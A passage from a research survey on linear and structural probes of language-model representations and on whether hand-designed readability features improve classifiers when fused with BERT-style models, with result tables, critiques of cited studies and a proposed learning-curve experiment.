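A linear probe can usually label the smallest phrase that contains a word, but its accuracy falls quickly at higher levels of the parse tree. It correctly labels the phrase two levels above the smallest one only two-thirds of the time.

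The conjunct task asks which words belong to the items that a word like *and* joins. In *the old dog and the cat that stole the fish*, a probe has to identify *the cat that stole the fish* as the second item. BERT-base scored 43.9 and BERT-large 47.8. These low scores could mean that the information is missing or that the probe is too weak, so Liu and colleagues tried stronger probes on ELMo. For the highest phrase in the table, a linear probe scored 67.5 and a nonlinear one 78.8. A probe that could combine the vectors of several words scored 85.0, and a larger version scored 90.4. On conjuncts, the scores ranged from 38.7 for the linear probe to 87.1 for the largest. Liu and colleagues conclude that ELMo's vectors don't capture the information these two tasks need. A more cautious reading is that no single word's vector supplies this information, but the vectors of the whole sentence do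 if the probe can learn to combine them.

Edge probing gives higher scores for phrases partly because Tenney and colleagues gave the probe the start and end of each phrase, so it only had to name the type. BERT-large scored 87.0 on this task, and its word vectors alone scored 69.0. For ELMo, a baseline that added just two neighbouring words on each side did as well as the full model, so naming a phrase's type rarely requires the rest of the sentence, though finding its boundaries often does.

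### Tree depth

The translation network scored 51.7% on tree depth, only 5.5 points above the untrained network. Even a network trained to write out parse trees scored just 63.8%, and Conneau and colleagues discount that score because the same parser produced both its training data and the probing labels. Fine-tuned BERT scored 36% in the Alzheimer's study, lower than the untrained network and about the same as averaged word vectors.

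Tree depth is hard to recover because it is the length of the longest chain of links, so one misjudged link on that chain changes the answer. Probes are also worst at recovering the links furthest from the top. In ordinary text, longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, so a probe can predict depth fairly well from length alone. Conneau and colleagues limited this shortcut by choosing sentences in which depth and length were nearly unrelated. Probes do not reliably recover exact depth, and a good score for approximate depth means little unless the researcher has controlled for length.

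### Semantic roles

The edge probe reached an F1 of 92.3 on semantic roles with BERT-large, compared with 76.5 with word vectors alone. Tenney and colleagues found that most of this gain came from the core roles, such as who pushed whom, which follow closely from syntax. The probe scored 94.6 on core roles and 86.9 on others, such as cause and purpose.

The probe improved less on finer judgements. When it predicted whether a participant was aware of the event or changed state in it, BERT-large raised F1 from 79.6 to 85.8 on one dataset and from 81.6 to 84.1 on another. On pronouns that take some reasoning to resolve, BERT-large raised the score from 53.0 to 61.4, with a margin of error of about six points.

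The linear probe results in the table above suggest that individual semantic links are also accessible. Wu and colleagues found with RoBERTa that recovering the whole graph for a sentence is much harder.

### Spelling, counts and ratios

Most LFTK features are counts and ratios over a whole text, and the three standard probing suites barely cover them. The only such count they test is sentence length, and none of them tests average word length, type-token ratio or punctuation. The most direct evidence on these three features comes from *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, which recovered all of them from ModernBERT with linear probes.

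For some ratios, simple algebra fills the gap. Suppose a linear function of a token's vector h_i gives 1 for nouns and 0 for everything else. Applied to the average vector of a text with *n* tokens, the same function gives

w·(1/n Σ h_i) + b = 1/n Σ (w·h_i + b)

which is the share of nouns. If a linear function can recover a property from single tokens, then its share of the text is accessible from the averaged vector. Real probes make mistakes on individual words, but some of these cancel out. This covers part-of-speech shares, which are among the most common hand-designed features. It doesn't apply to the vector of BERT's special marker, which is not an average.

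The noun count is different because it equals the share multiplied by *n*. An average doesn't directly include the number of vectors that went into it, and multiplying two quantities isn't a linear operation. The algebra doesn't cover type-token ratio either, because that ratio depends on which words match each other.

Average word length raises a separate problem because it depends on spelling. BERT receives each token as a vocabulary index, without its letters. The vector for *dog* contains the word's length in the sense that it identifies a token whose spelling is fixed, but BERT must learn anything about word length from how people use the word. A linear probe can therefore recover average word length from the averaged vector only if pretraining happens to make each token's length linearly readable. The ModernBERT result suggests that it does to some extent. A success with ELMo would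 be little evidence about BERT, because ELMo builds its word vectors from characters.

### Larger models

The best recent evidence on syntax comes from Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*. They used a structural probe, a method that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. It learns a matrix B so that the squared distance

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

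between two words' vectors matches the number of links between those words in the dependency tree. An algorithm then connects the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained this probe, and an extension that also predicts the type and direction of each link, on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using 11,827 hand-parsed sentences.

Overall, the probes did far better than the same tree-building algorithm applied to the models' untransformed vectors. But their accuracy was lower when the linked words were farther apart and when the link was deeper in the tree. For links about ten levels down, the probes did no better than the untransformed vectors. The researchers also generated 80,000 artificial sentences to vary one factor at a time. Putting a few adverbs between subject and verb, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, lowered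 accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. Word predictability had little effect on accuracy.

Models about 20 times the size of BERT-large show the same weakness that earlier probes found. These probes would get tree depth wrong most often in long, nested sentences, the sentences a depth feature is supposed to pick out. The weakness may lie in the probe, since a model could store links between distant words in a form that the probe's distance measure doesn't capture.

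Probe scores may also be weak evidence of how well a model handles grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested 32 open-weight models and found that the syntax a probe recovers from a model does not predict its performance on targeted tests of English syntax.

Other recent work is less informative about hand-designed features. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) probed two models with about a billion parameters each for whether a sentence is idiomatic. The best accuracy was 97.5% in the later layers of Llama-3.2-1B and 85% at the input layer of Gemma-3-1B. They had only 40 sentences, so 97.5% means 39 correct. Their examples of the two classes, *the dog is outside* and *bite the bullet*, also differ in grammatical form, which a probe could use instead of meaning.

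*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) covers a more suitable set of features, with 43 measures from Profiling-UD that include sentence length, part-of-speech shares and tree depth. But it uses these features to predict how many dimensions the vectors of Pythia, Qwen and Apertus models occupy around each text, so it doesn't show whether a probe could recover the features from those vectors.

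### Control tasks and selectivity

The main objection to all these scores is that a probe is a trained classifier. Given enough labelled words, it could learn from the labels that *dog* is a noun, using the vector only to identify the word. High accuracy would then show only that the vector identifies the word, which almost any vector does.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is just memorising labels. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that *dog* might always count as an adverb, and trained the same probe on these labels. Because the labels follow no linguistic pattern, the probe can score well only by memorising them. For dependencies, they randomly assigned each word to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. They defined selectivity as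 accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Task | Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Nonlinear, far fewer hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
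| Dependencies | Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

A bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying one word's vector by a learned matrix and then by the other word's vector. Hewitt and Liang's text gives the probe's selectivity as 16.7 at the default settings, but their table shows that figure only with dropout, which randomly sets inputs to zero during training.

The large nonlinear probe learned nonsense tags almost as well as real part-of-speech tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is poor evidence of what ELMo encodes. The linear probe had practically the same accuracy on the real tags but was much worse at memorising the nonsense ones, which supports the claim that parts of speech are accessible in ELMo. The large probe's ability to memorise is also a reason to distrust dependency scores from large probes.

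Selectivity is an imperfect measure because the random label depends on the word and the vector encodes the word, so a high control score partly reflects the vector. This problem affected a probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) that works by prompting the model. It scored 74.5% on the random tags, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

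### Untrained models

Another control is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. The results vary widely, partly because researchers mean different things by "untrained". Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A linear probe for parts of speech then scored 96.3%, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. The probe's selectivity differed more, at 20.6 on the partly randomised network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. Tenney and colleagues used a similar baseline and found that ELMo's learned weights accounted for more than 70% of its improvement over word vectors.

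Liu and colleagues also tested an ELMo with no training at all. A linear probe on its first contextual layer averaged 39.3 across their target tasks, compared with 60.6 for GloVe and 79.1 for trained ELMo. Much of a probe's performance on "untrained" networks therefore comes from the trained word vectors those networks keep. Pretraining produced those vectors too, so a small gap between a trained network and such a baseline doesn't mean that pretraining contributed little.

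### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, argued that accuracy leaves out how much effort a probe needs to reach it. Imagine two people who both have the vectors for a set of words, only one of whom has the labels and wants to send them using as few bits as possible. One version of their method, the online code, works as follows:

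1. The sender transmits the labels for the first 0.1% of the words without any prediction. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits, or about 5.5 bits for 45 parts of speech.
2. Both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so good predictions are cheap.
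4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time, until no labels remain.

If t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | labels already sent)

A probe gives a shorter code when it can learn the pattern from a few examples than when it must memorise each word. Description length therefore reflects the number of examples a probe needs, which V-information does not measure.

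On ELMo's word vectors, the probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random labels better. Description length, which is shorter when labels are easier to extract, gave the correct order, with 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs on these vectors, accuracy gave the wrong order in eight and description length in none.

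The method also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly. This table shows results for ELMo's first contextual layer, with code lengths in kilobits. The untrained network again uses the trained word vectors.

| Property | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Code, trained | Code, untrained | Code, word vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 | 462 |
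| Phrase type | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Type of syntactic link | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 | 175 |
| Semantic role | 91.9 | 84.4 | 212 | 365 | 381 |
| Same referent | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 | 60 |

For phrase types and semantic roles, random layers shorten the code only slightly, while trained layers cut it by almost half. This is stronger evidence than accuracy that pretraining makes these properties easier to extract, but it comes from a nonlinear probe on a model from 2018.

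### Memorised test items

Part of the problem may lie in the datasets. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examined 17 datasets, most of them from the suites of Tenney and Liu. In many of them, a probe could label a large share of the test items by recalling the same word or phrase from the training data. The researchers removed those items and compared BERT with a version whose weights were all random. The results below are for linear probes on the top layer.

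| Property | Items removed | BERT | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97% | 83.3 | 24.8 |
| Chunks | 90% | 81.4 | 50.3 |
| Type of syntactic link | 62% | 78.6 | 33.6 |
| Phrase type | 45% | 62.2 | 38.2 |
| Semantic role | 32% | 67.8 | 44.5 |
| Whether a syntactic link joins two words | 68% | 64.5 | 63.1 |

BERT does much better than the random network on the first five properties, which supports the view that pretraining makes them accessible. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that the similar scores of trained and random networks were largely due to the datasets, and that description length may be unnecessary for large datasets.

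That conclusion slightly overstates their results. Judging from the drops they report, BERT scored about 97% on parts of speech before the filtering and the random network about 66%, so the gap was already obvious. Earlier studies found smaller gaps partly because their random networks used trained word vectors. The filtered test is also unusually hard, since it keeps only the 3% of words for which memorization doesn't help.

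In the last row, BERT is barely better than random, even though Liu and colleagues' linear probe scored 88.8 on this task, because the probes received different inputs. Ray Choudhury and Kalra averaged the two words' vectors, and a linear function of an average adds up a separate score for each word. It cannot capture whether the two words fit together, for the same reason that it cannot compute an exclusive-or. Liu and colleagues gave the probe both vectors and their element-by-element product, which lets it respond to combinations. With a nonlinear probe, BERT's filtered score rose to 86.7, but the random network also reached 80.1. Whether syntactic links count as accessible depends heavily on the choice of input and probe.

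### From single probes to a whole feature set

Probes can recover parts of speech and the types of links between nearby words, and these results hold up under nearly every control. Probes can also recover approximate sentence length, but they can't reliably recover exact tree depth, links between distant words or the boundaries of conjuncts. There is too little evidence to tell whether they can recover type-token ratio, spelling or counts over long documents.

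Many successful probes would not together show that a model's vector contains all the information in a feature set such as LFTK, which has 220 features. Most successful probes use the vectors of single words, while a text classifier usually receives one vector for the whole text. The successes also come from different layers. In BERT-base, part of speech is most accessible at layer 6 and syntactic links at layer 9, so both are less accessible to a classifier that receives only the top layer.

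Researchers also tend to probe for one property at a time and report how much of it they recover, but the part they miss can matter. Suppose a linear probe explains 95% of the variation in a feature *f*, so that

f = f̂ + r

where f̂ is the probe's prediction and *r* is the error. Giving *f* to a linear classifier that already has the vector supplies only one new thing, which is *r*. If essay grades happen to depend on *r*, the feature will improve predictions despite its excellent probe score. With 220 features there are 220 such errors, and some combination of them could predict the grade even if no single one does.

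## Why added features help in some studies and not in others

Fusion directly tests whether a whole feature set improves a classifier. Researchers have tried it most often in readability assessment, the task of predicting how hard a text is to read. Two early studies in this area ran nearly the same experiment and drew opposite conclusions.

### Opposite answers on readability

Deutsch, Jasbi and Shieber (2020) used two corpora in *Linguistic Features for Readability Assessment*. The balanced version of WeeBit has 3,125 texts for readers aged 7 to 16, taken from a school magazine and a BBC education website. Newsela has 1,911 news articles, each with up to four simplified versions. The researchers computed features with software based on 86 descriptions in the readability literature and added a few of their own. They fine-tuned BERT, added its predicted level to the features as a single number,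 and trained an SVM on the combined set. They did the same with a hierarchical attention network, which combines words into sentences and sentences into a document but is not a pretrained language model. They reported scores as weighted F1.

| Input | Newsela | WeeBit |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.758 | 0.767 |
| BERT | 0.544 | 0.839 |
| BERT and features | 0.768 | 0.834 |
| Hierarchical network | 0.802 | 0.751 |
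| Hierarchical network and features | 0.801 | 0.786 |

The best model on each corpus did not use the hand-designed features. Deutsch and colleagues took this as preliminary evidence that the best deep learning models already represent those features.

For pretrained models, only the WeeBit result supports that conclusion. The best model on Newsela was the hierarchical network, and its score varied so much between test folds (a standard deviation of 11 points) that a gain of several points could have gone unnoticed. Adding features raised BERT's score on Newsela by 22 points, but the combination scored only one point higher than the features alone, so BERT added little to what the features provided.

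Lee, Jang and Lee (2021), in *Pushing on Text Readability Assessment*, reported much better results for fusion. Their 255 features include readability formulas, which Wong and Tanner left out of their multilingual study because a formula already estimates the label. Lee, Jang and Lee gave a second classifier these features and the model's probabilities for all levels (soft labels), rather than a single predicted level. For BERT this classifier was usually gradient boosting, and for RoBERTa a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The table gives accuracy.

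| Corpus | Texts | Best features-only classifier | BERT | BERT and features | RoBERTa | RoBERTa and features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeeBit | 3,125 | 0.679 | 0.893 | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| OneStopEnglish | 567 | 0.778 | 0.801 | 0.982 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
| Cambridge | 300 | 0.685 | 0.573 | 0.687 | 0.680 | 0.763 |

OneStopEnglish contains 189 articles for adult learners, each written at three levels. Cambridge contains reading passages from five English exams. Lee and colleagues concluded that the features help little when the corpus is as large as WeeBit but can help a lot when data are scarce.

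Adding features raised BERT's score on Cambridge by 11 points, but as on Newsela, the combination did no better than the features alone. RoBERTa's gain on Cambridge is more informative because the combination beat both RoBERTa alone and the features alone by about eight points. On OneStopEnglish, adding features raised RoBERTa's score by 2.5 points to 99%, a difference of about seven texts if the five test sets of roughly 57 texts do not overlap.

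BERT's improvement on OneStopEnglish is harder to explain. BERT was wrong on 19.9% of texts and gradient boosting on 28.1%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 5.6% of texts, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would reach only 94.4% accuracy. The combination reached 98.2%. This is possible if the two are almost never wrong on the same text, or if BERT's probabilities often contain information about the right level when its first choice is wrong, but the result is surprising enough to need replication.

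Lee and colleagues also tried four second-stage classifiers with each of 14 feature sets for every neural model and reported the best of the 56 combinations. If they chose it by test score, some of the reported gain is due to chance.

### What makes up a fusion gain

With unlimited data and perfect training, an extra input can't make a classifier worse. But real classifiers learn from a limited number of examples and fall short of the best function in their family. If that shortfall is called the estimation error, *e*, the improvement from adding features F to a vector φ is

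observed gain = I_V(F → Y | φ) + [e(φ) − e(φ, F)] + test noise

when the score is log loss. The first term is the usable information that the features add. The difference in estimation error can go either way, because a feature may spare the classifier some learning, but every extra input is also something more to fit. Test noise comes from the particular texts in the test set and averages out to zero over many test sets.

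Linear regression shows how large the estimation error can be. Suppose a regression on 20 inputs leaves an unexplained variance of σ². With normally distributed inputs, a regression with *p* inputs and *n* training texts has an expected squared error on new texts of

σ² × (n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

The table gives the expected error after adding 100 features, in multiples of the original σ². In one case the features carry no new information, and in the other they cut the unexplained variance by a fifth. The calculations use the numbers of training texts that Lee and colleagues had for Cambridge and WeeBit.

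| Training texts | Original 20 inputs | With 100 uninformative features | With 100 informative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1.09 | 2.01 | 1.61 |
| 2,500 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 0.84 |

Adding the informative features raises the error by almost half with 240 texts and lowers it by a sixth with 2,500, although the features carry the same information in both cases. Penalising large weights would reduce this effect, but the example shows that extra features do not automatically help when the dataset is small.

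In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) report a case where adding features made a classifier perform worse. They studied people who review code written by AI agents. The classifier had to decide whether five consecutive comments by one reviewer came from the earlier or later half of that reviewer's comments. It could use two sets of inputs. The first was ten hand-designed features, including lexical diversity and the use of technical terms. The second was three statistics from a sentence-embedding model, which measured how far the comments had moved from the reviewer's first ones and how much they differed from each other.

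| Input | Small neural network, F1 | Small neural network, accuracy | Logistic regression, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three embedding statistics | 0.74 | 0.660 | 0.634 |
| Embedding statistics and ten designed features | 0.67 | 0.612 | 0.632 |

The combined input still includes all three embedding statistics, so the drop can't come from lost information. Logistic regression's performance barely changed, which suggests the neural network fitted accidental patterns in the extra features. The F1 scores make the embedding result look better than it is, because a rule that always answers "later" scores 0.71. The study doesn't test whether the embeddings contain the designed features, since the classifier never received the embeddings themselves.

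### Training-set size

Both readability studies checked whether the benefit of features depends on the amount of training data. Deutsch and colleagues found that the benefit disappeared with more than about 200 WeeBit training texts, but they tested a convolutional network, an older design without BERT's pretraining. Lee and colleagues trained BERT on 50 to 750 WeeBit texts. Adding features raised accuracy by one to five points at every size, and the gain shrank as the data grew.

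Comparisons between corpora are less clear. BERT gained more from added features on OneStopEnglish than on Cambridge, even though Cambridge is about half the size. Liu and Lee (2023), in *Hybrid Models for Sentence Readability Assessment*, tested single sentences and found the expected larger gain on the smaller dataset. Adding BART-large's predicted level to 255 features raised accuracy from 67.9% to 72.9% on 650 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. On 19,904 sentences from OneStopEnglish, the best combination improved on BART-large by only one point, from 57.1% to 58.1%. Both gains were statistically significant. But the labels also differ in quality. At least 14 of 20 raters agreed on each *Wall Street Journal* sentence, while each OneStopEnglish sentence takes the level of the article version it appears in.

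Wilkens, Watrin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring hybrid approaches to readability*, avoided this problem by shrinking two corpora to about 330 texts each, the size of the smallest corpora in their study. The two were CLEAR, which contains English excerpts that teachers compared for difficulty, and FLE, which contains texts from textbooks of French as a foreign language. The researchers selected 500 features for CLEAR and 200 for FLE, then trained a random forest on these features and the prediction of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model.

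The scores are R², which penalises predictions on the wrong scale even when they rank the texts correctly. To correct for this, the "rescaled" column shows the square of the correlation Wilkens and colleagues report between RoBERTa's predictions and the labels, which is roughly the R² RoBERTa would reach after the best linear adjustment.

| Corpus | Texts | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, rescaled | Features | RoBERTa and features |
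|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 4,716 | 0.598 | 0.71 | 0.578 | 0.722 |
| CLEAR, reduced | about 330 | 0.256 | 0.39 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| FLE | 2,734 | 0.671 | 0.69 | 0.681 | 0.724 |
| FLE, reduced | about 330 | 0.561 | 0.60 | 0.613 | 0.660 |

On the full CLEAR corpus, R² rises by 0.12 when features are added, a large gain for a corpus bigger than WeeBit. Rescaling RoBERTa's predictions, which the random forest can do without using any features, would account for about 0.11 of that gain. The gain beyond rescaling is about 0.01 on full CLEAR and 0.11 on the reduced version, compared with about 0.04 on full FLE and 0.06 on its reduced version. Training-set size therefore seems to matter, though the features still helped somewhat on FLE with more than 1,600 training texts.

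A random forest trained on RoBERTa's prediction alone would have shown the effect of rescaling directly. Deutsch and colleagues ran the equivalent test with an SVM, and BERT's scores hardly changed, so rescaling does not explain their results.

### The way the features are joined

Most of these studies add features to a model's final prediction rather than to its vector, so they measure what the features contribute beyond the prediction. A vector may encode average sentence length accurately even though an output layer fine-tuned on a few hundred texts makes poor use of it. Adding the feature would then improve the result without supplying anything the vector lacks. A gain from adding features to predictions is therefore weak evidence against the subset view.

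The second classifier can also learn to rely too heavily on the neural model. Lee and colleagues trained it on the neural model's predictions for texts that the neural model had already trained on. Such predictions are usually more accurate than those for new texts, so the second classifier would give the features less weight, hiding some of their value. Using a copy of the model not trained on a given text to predict that text avoids this problem.

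Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Syntactic Dense Embedding with Correlation Graph for Automatic Readability Assessment*, show how much the result depends on the form of the features. They averaged the token vectors from a frozen BERT and trained a neural network on that average together with the features, which took one of several forms. The simplest form was the raw values. Another replaced each value with a list of its distances to a set of reference points, or bins. A third used a matrix to turn the whole feature list into a new vector in which correlated features have similar effects. The table gives the accuracy for each form.

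| Corpus | Texts | BERT | With raw features | With binned features | With correlation-based vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese schoolbooks | 1,232 | 0.396 | 0.435 | 0.376 | 0.473 |
| Chinese for foreigners | 1,502 | 0.678 | 0.685 | 0.598 | 0.682 |
| English textbooks | 276 | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.949 | 0.909 |
| WeeBit | 2,500 | 0.835 | 0.856 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| OneStopEnglish | 567 | 0.816 | 0.823 | 0.753 | 0.850 |
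| Cambridge | 326 | 0.696 | 0.718 | 0.721 | 0.749 |

Binning lowered accuracy on four corpora and raised it by 11 points on another. The correlation-based vector is a linear function of the raw features, so it can't contain information about a text that they lack. Yet using it in place of the raw features raised the score by nearly four points on the Chinese schoolbooks. Differences like this must come from how well the network learns or from test noise.

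Wilkens and colleagues also found that results depended on how the features were added. On the full FLE corpus, joining features to RoBERTa's prediction raised R² from 0.671 to 0.724. Joining them to RoBERTa's vector, with an extra network on each side, lowered R² to 0.552, and training RoBERTa to predict each feature as a side task lowered it to 0.389. Liu and Lee also tried adding the feature values after the sentence in BART-large's input, and accuracy on the newspaper sentences fell from 67.9% to 62.9%.

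*BERT Embeddings for Automatic Readability Assessment* (Imperial, 2021) tested more directly whether BERT already contains the information in hand-designed features, by joining the features to BERT's averaged vector without fine-tuning. It used three corpora, which were OneStopEnglish, a set of 168 American school texts and a set of 265 Filipino storybooks, with 155 features for English and 54 for Filipino. With three classifiers per corpus, the combination beat BERT's vector in eight of nine comparisons. On OneStopEnglish, logistic regression scored an F1 of 0.620 with BERT's vector, 0.676 with the features and 0.732 with both. Adding features hurt only the random forest on Filipino, lowering its F1 from 0.504 to 0.467, although the same features helped the other two classifiers. A random forest considers only a random selection of inputs at each step, so adding weak features can leave better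 ones out of the selection.

These results suggest that simple classifiers had difficulty extracting some of the features' information from frozen BERT, but there were too few texts to show that the information was absent from the vector. Imperial also removed the syntactic and semantic features, found no statistically significant change, and concluded that BERT can fully replace them. That conclusion is too strong because the best F1 on Filipino fell from 0.571 to 0.507 and the test compared only a handful of scores.

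### Documents longer than the input limit

Deutsch and colleagues gave BERT only the first 128 tokens of each text. Their features include counts over the whole document, so for longer texts the features supplied information that BERT lacked. This probably explains part of BERT's gain on Newsela.

Truncation can't be the whole explanation, though. Lee and colleagues counted 2,374 texts of more than 128 tokens in balanced WeeBit, about three-quarters of the corpus, yet adding features did not help Deutsch and colleagues' BERT there. The difference may lie in the topics. WeeBit's topics vary with reading level, so a classifier that uses only the proportion of each word scores 0.789. A similar classifier scores only 0.296 on Newsela, where the same story appears at several levels. BERT may therefore be able to infer a WeeBit text's level from the topic of its opening, which it could not do for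 a Newsela article.

Truncation is also no explanation for gains on single sentences, such as those in Liu and Lee's study.

### Model size

A larger model may learn more of what the features measure. In *The Death of Feature Engineering?*, Li and Zhang (2024) tested this on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, including some questions that the passages don't answer. They gave BERT four features for each token: its part of speech, its grammatical relation, its named-entity type and whether it is a very common word. With these features, F1 rose from 74.7 to 76.9 for BERT-base but barely changed for BERT-large, going from 81.3 to 81.2.

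This evidence is weak because the version with features also has an extra layer, which could help a little by itself, and because the reported figures conflict. In Li and Zhang's table of answered and unanswered questions, their model correctly judges whether an answer exists only 50.5% of the time. It could not have matched more than 50.5% of the answers exactly, but they report 78.2%. Wu and colleagues' results also suggest otherwise, since the semantic graphs they added to RoBERTa helped the larger version as much as the smaller one.

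Features can still improve on the ratings of much larger models. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, Grossman and Chen (2026) prompted language models to rate texts without training them on the task. They mainly used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for English and the 32-billion-parameter Aya Expanse for other languages, both from 2024. They averaged each rating with the score from a readability formula, giving the rating more weight when the model's stated confidence was higher. Adding the formula improved performance by an average of 0.027 across 14 datasets. Performance was measured as correlation with human ratings, except on three datasets, where it was accuracy at picking the easier of two texts. The formula did not improve performance on CLEAR or on a set of Greek language textbooks.

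No classifier is trained, so fitting the labels contributes to this gain only through Grossman and Chen's choice of the best formula for each dataset. But averaging two imperfect ratings often helps simply because their errors partly cancel. As with essay grades, a model's rating is a poor measure of what its vector contains.

### Ceiling effects

Features can't improve a classifier that already does as well as the labels allow. Human judgements of difficulty are inconsistent, and both Deutsch et al. and Lee et al. suspected that models were near this limit on WeeBit. Lee et al.'s four combined models all scored between 0.892 and 0.905 there, which is consistent with a shared limit.

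Deutsch and colleagues found no gain from adding features, even though their BERT model had room to improve. It scored 0.839, and Lee and colleagues later reached 0.893 with BERT on essentially the same data. This is the best evidence in these studies that BERT already contains the information in the features, although it concerns only one corpus and one way of combining BERT with the features, which reduced BERT's output to a single number.

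### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Learning curves would separate most of these explanations. A researcher would choose a current model that can read each text in full, freeze it, and train the same classifier on steadily larger samples, with several runs at each size. At every size, the classifier would receive one of four inputs:

- the model's vector
- the features
- the vector and the features
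- the vector and a shuffled copy of the features, in which each text has the values of another text

The shuffled features carry no information about the text, so any drop in performance they cause comes from fitting extra inputs. If the gain from the real features shrinks to zero as the sample grows, they were mainly helping the classifier learn from fewer examples. If the gain levels off above zero, they probably supply information that this family of classifiers cannot extract from the vector. Repeating the experiment with a more flexible classifier would show whether that information is missing from the vector or only hard to extract. Using models of different sizes would test the effect of scale.

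The test set has to be large. If exactly one of two classifiers is right on 5% of the texts, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(0.05/m) for *m* test texts. Detecting a one-point gain at two standard errors therefore takes about 2,000 test texts. Cambridge has only 300 texts in total, but CLEAR has enough to set aside 2,000 for testing and leave about 2,700 for training. The existing curves stop well short of 2,700 training texts. The curve from Lee and colleagues, which uses the original BERT, ends at 750, where the features still help.

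## Whether models use the features they encode

Feature fusion doesn't show whether a model's output depends on a feature that can be read from its vector. Suppose the vector has two components, h₁ and h₂, and the output is 3h₁. If h₂ equals the noun count, a linear probe can recover the noun count perfectly, but changing h₂ doesn't change the output. More generally, if the output is u·h and the probe's prediction is w·h, adding tw to the vector changes the output by t(u·w), which is zero when u and w are perpendicular.

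Moving a vector along a probe's direction can also suggest that the model uses a feature when it doesn't. If h₁ is sentence length, which rises with the noun count, a probe may predict the noun count partly from h₁. Moving the vector along that probe's direction then changes h₁, and so changes the output, even though the model uses only length.

In *You can lead a horse to water*, Pavlick (2020) noted that probes found rich information about syntax in pretrained models, but the models consistently failed to use it on specially designed test sentences. Pavlick argued that the best explanation was how accessible each feature was after pretraining, and that fine-tuning had not simply erased the information.

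A probe can also pick the wrong direction for a feature that the model does use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derived the weight that a linear regression places on each principal component of the vectors:

weight = covariance with the feature / (variance of the component + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Suppose one component has variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second component, which hardly varies. When λ/n is 0.01, the weights are 0.495 and 0.099.

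Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with people's birth years. They took the part of one person's vector along the probe's direction, put it into another person's vector, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. The squared error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no change to the vector, and 7.1 with the best penalised probe. The unpenalised probe fitted the birth years better, though, with an error of 0.07 against 0.25. Some of that better fit is overfitting, since they fitted 4,096 weights to 8,000 names and had no separate test set. They found the same result in a toy transformer, where overfitting can't explain it because they used every possible input up to a fixed length.

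### Ranking readability features with SHAP

Wong and Tanner ran the most direct test of whether models use hand-designed features, on 9,685 sentences in five languages from the README++ corpus. For each language, they trained a logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest on LFTK features, then ranked the features by how much each classifier relied on them.

The ranking used SHAP, a method that *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features. Each feature's share is the average change in the prediction when its value is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features. In a linear model with independent features, this is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. For example, if each word adds 0.1 to a difficulty score and the average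 sentence has 20 words, a 30-word sentence gets 1.0 from its length.

Wong and Tanner averaged the absolute SHAP values over all test sentences and all six reading levels, then averaged each feature's rank across the three classifiers. The English top ten were:

1. words of more than two syllables
2. characters
3. characters per word
4. nouns
5. average age at which people learn the words
6. type-token ratio
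7. adpositions (words such as *of* and *in*)
8. determiners
9. punctuation marks per sentence
10. pronouns per word

High values of most of these pushed predictions towards harder levels. Type-token ratio and pronouns pushed the other way.

### From features to directions

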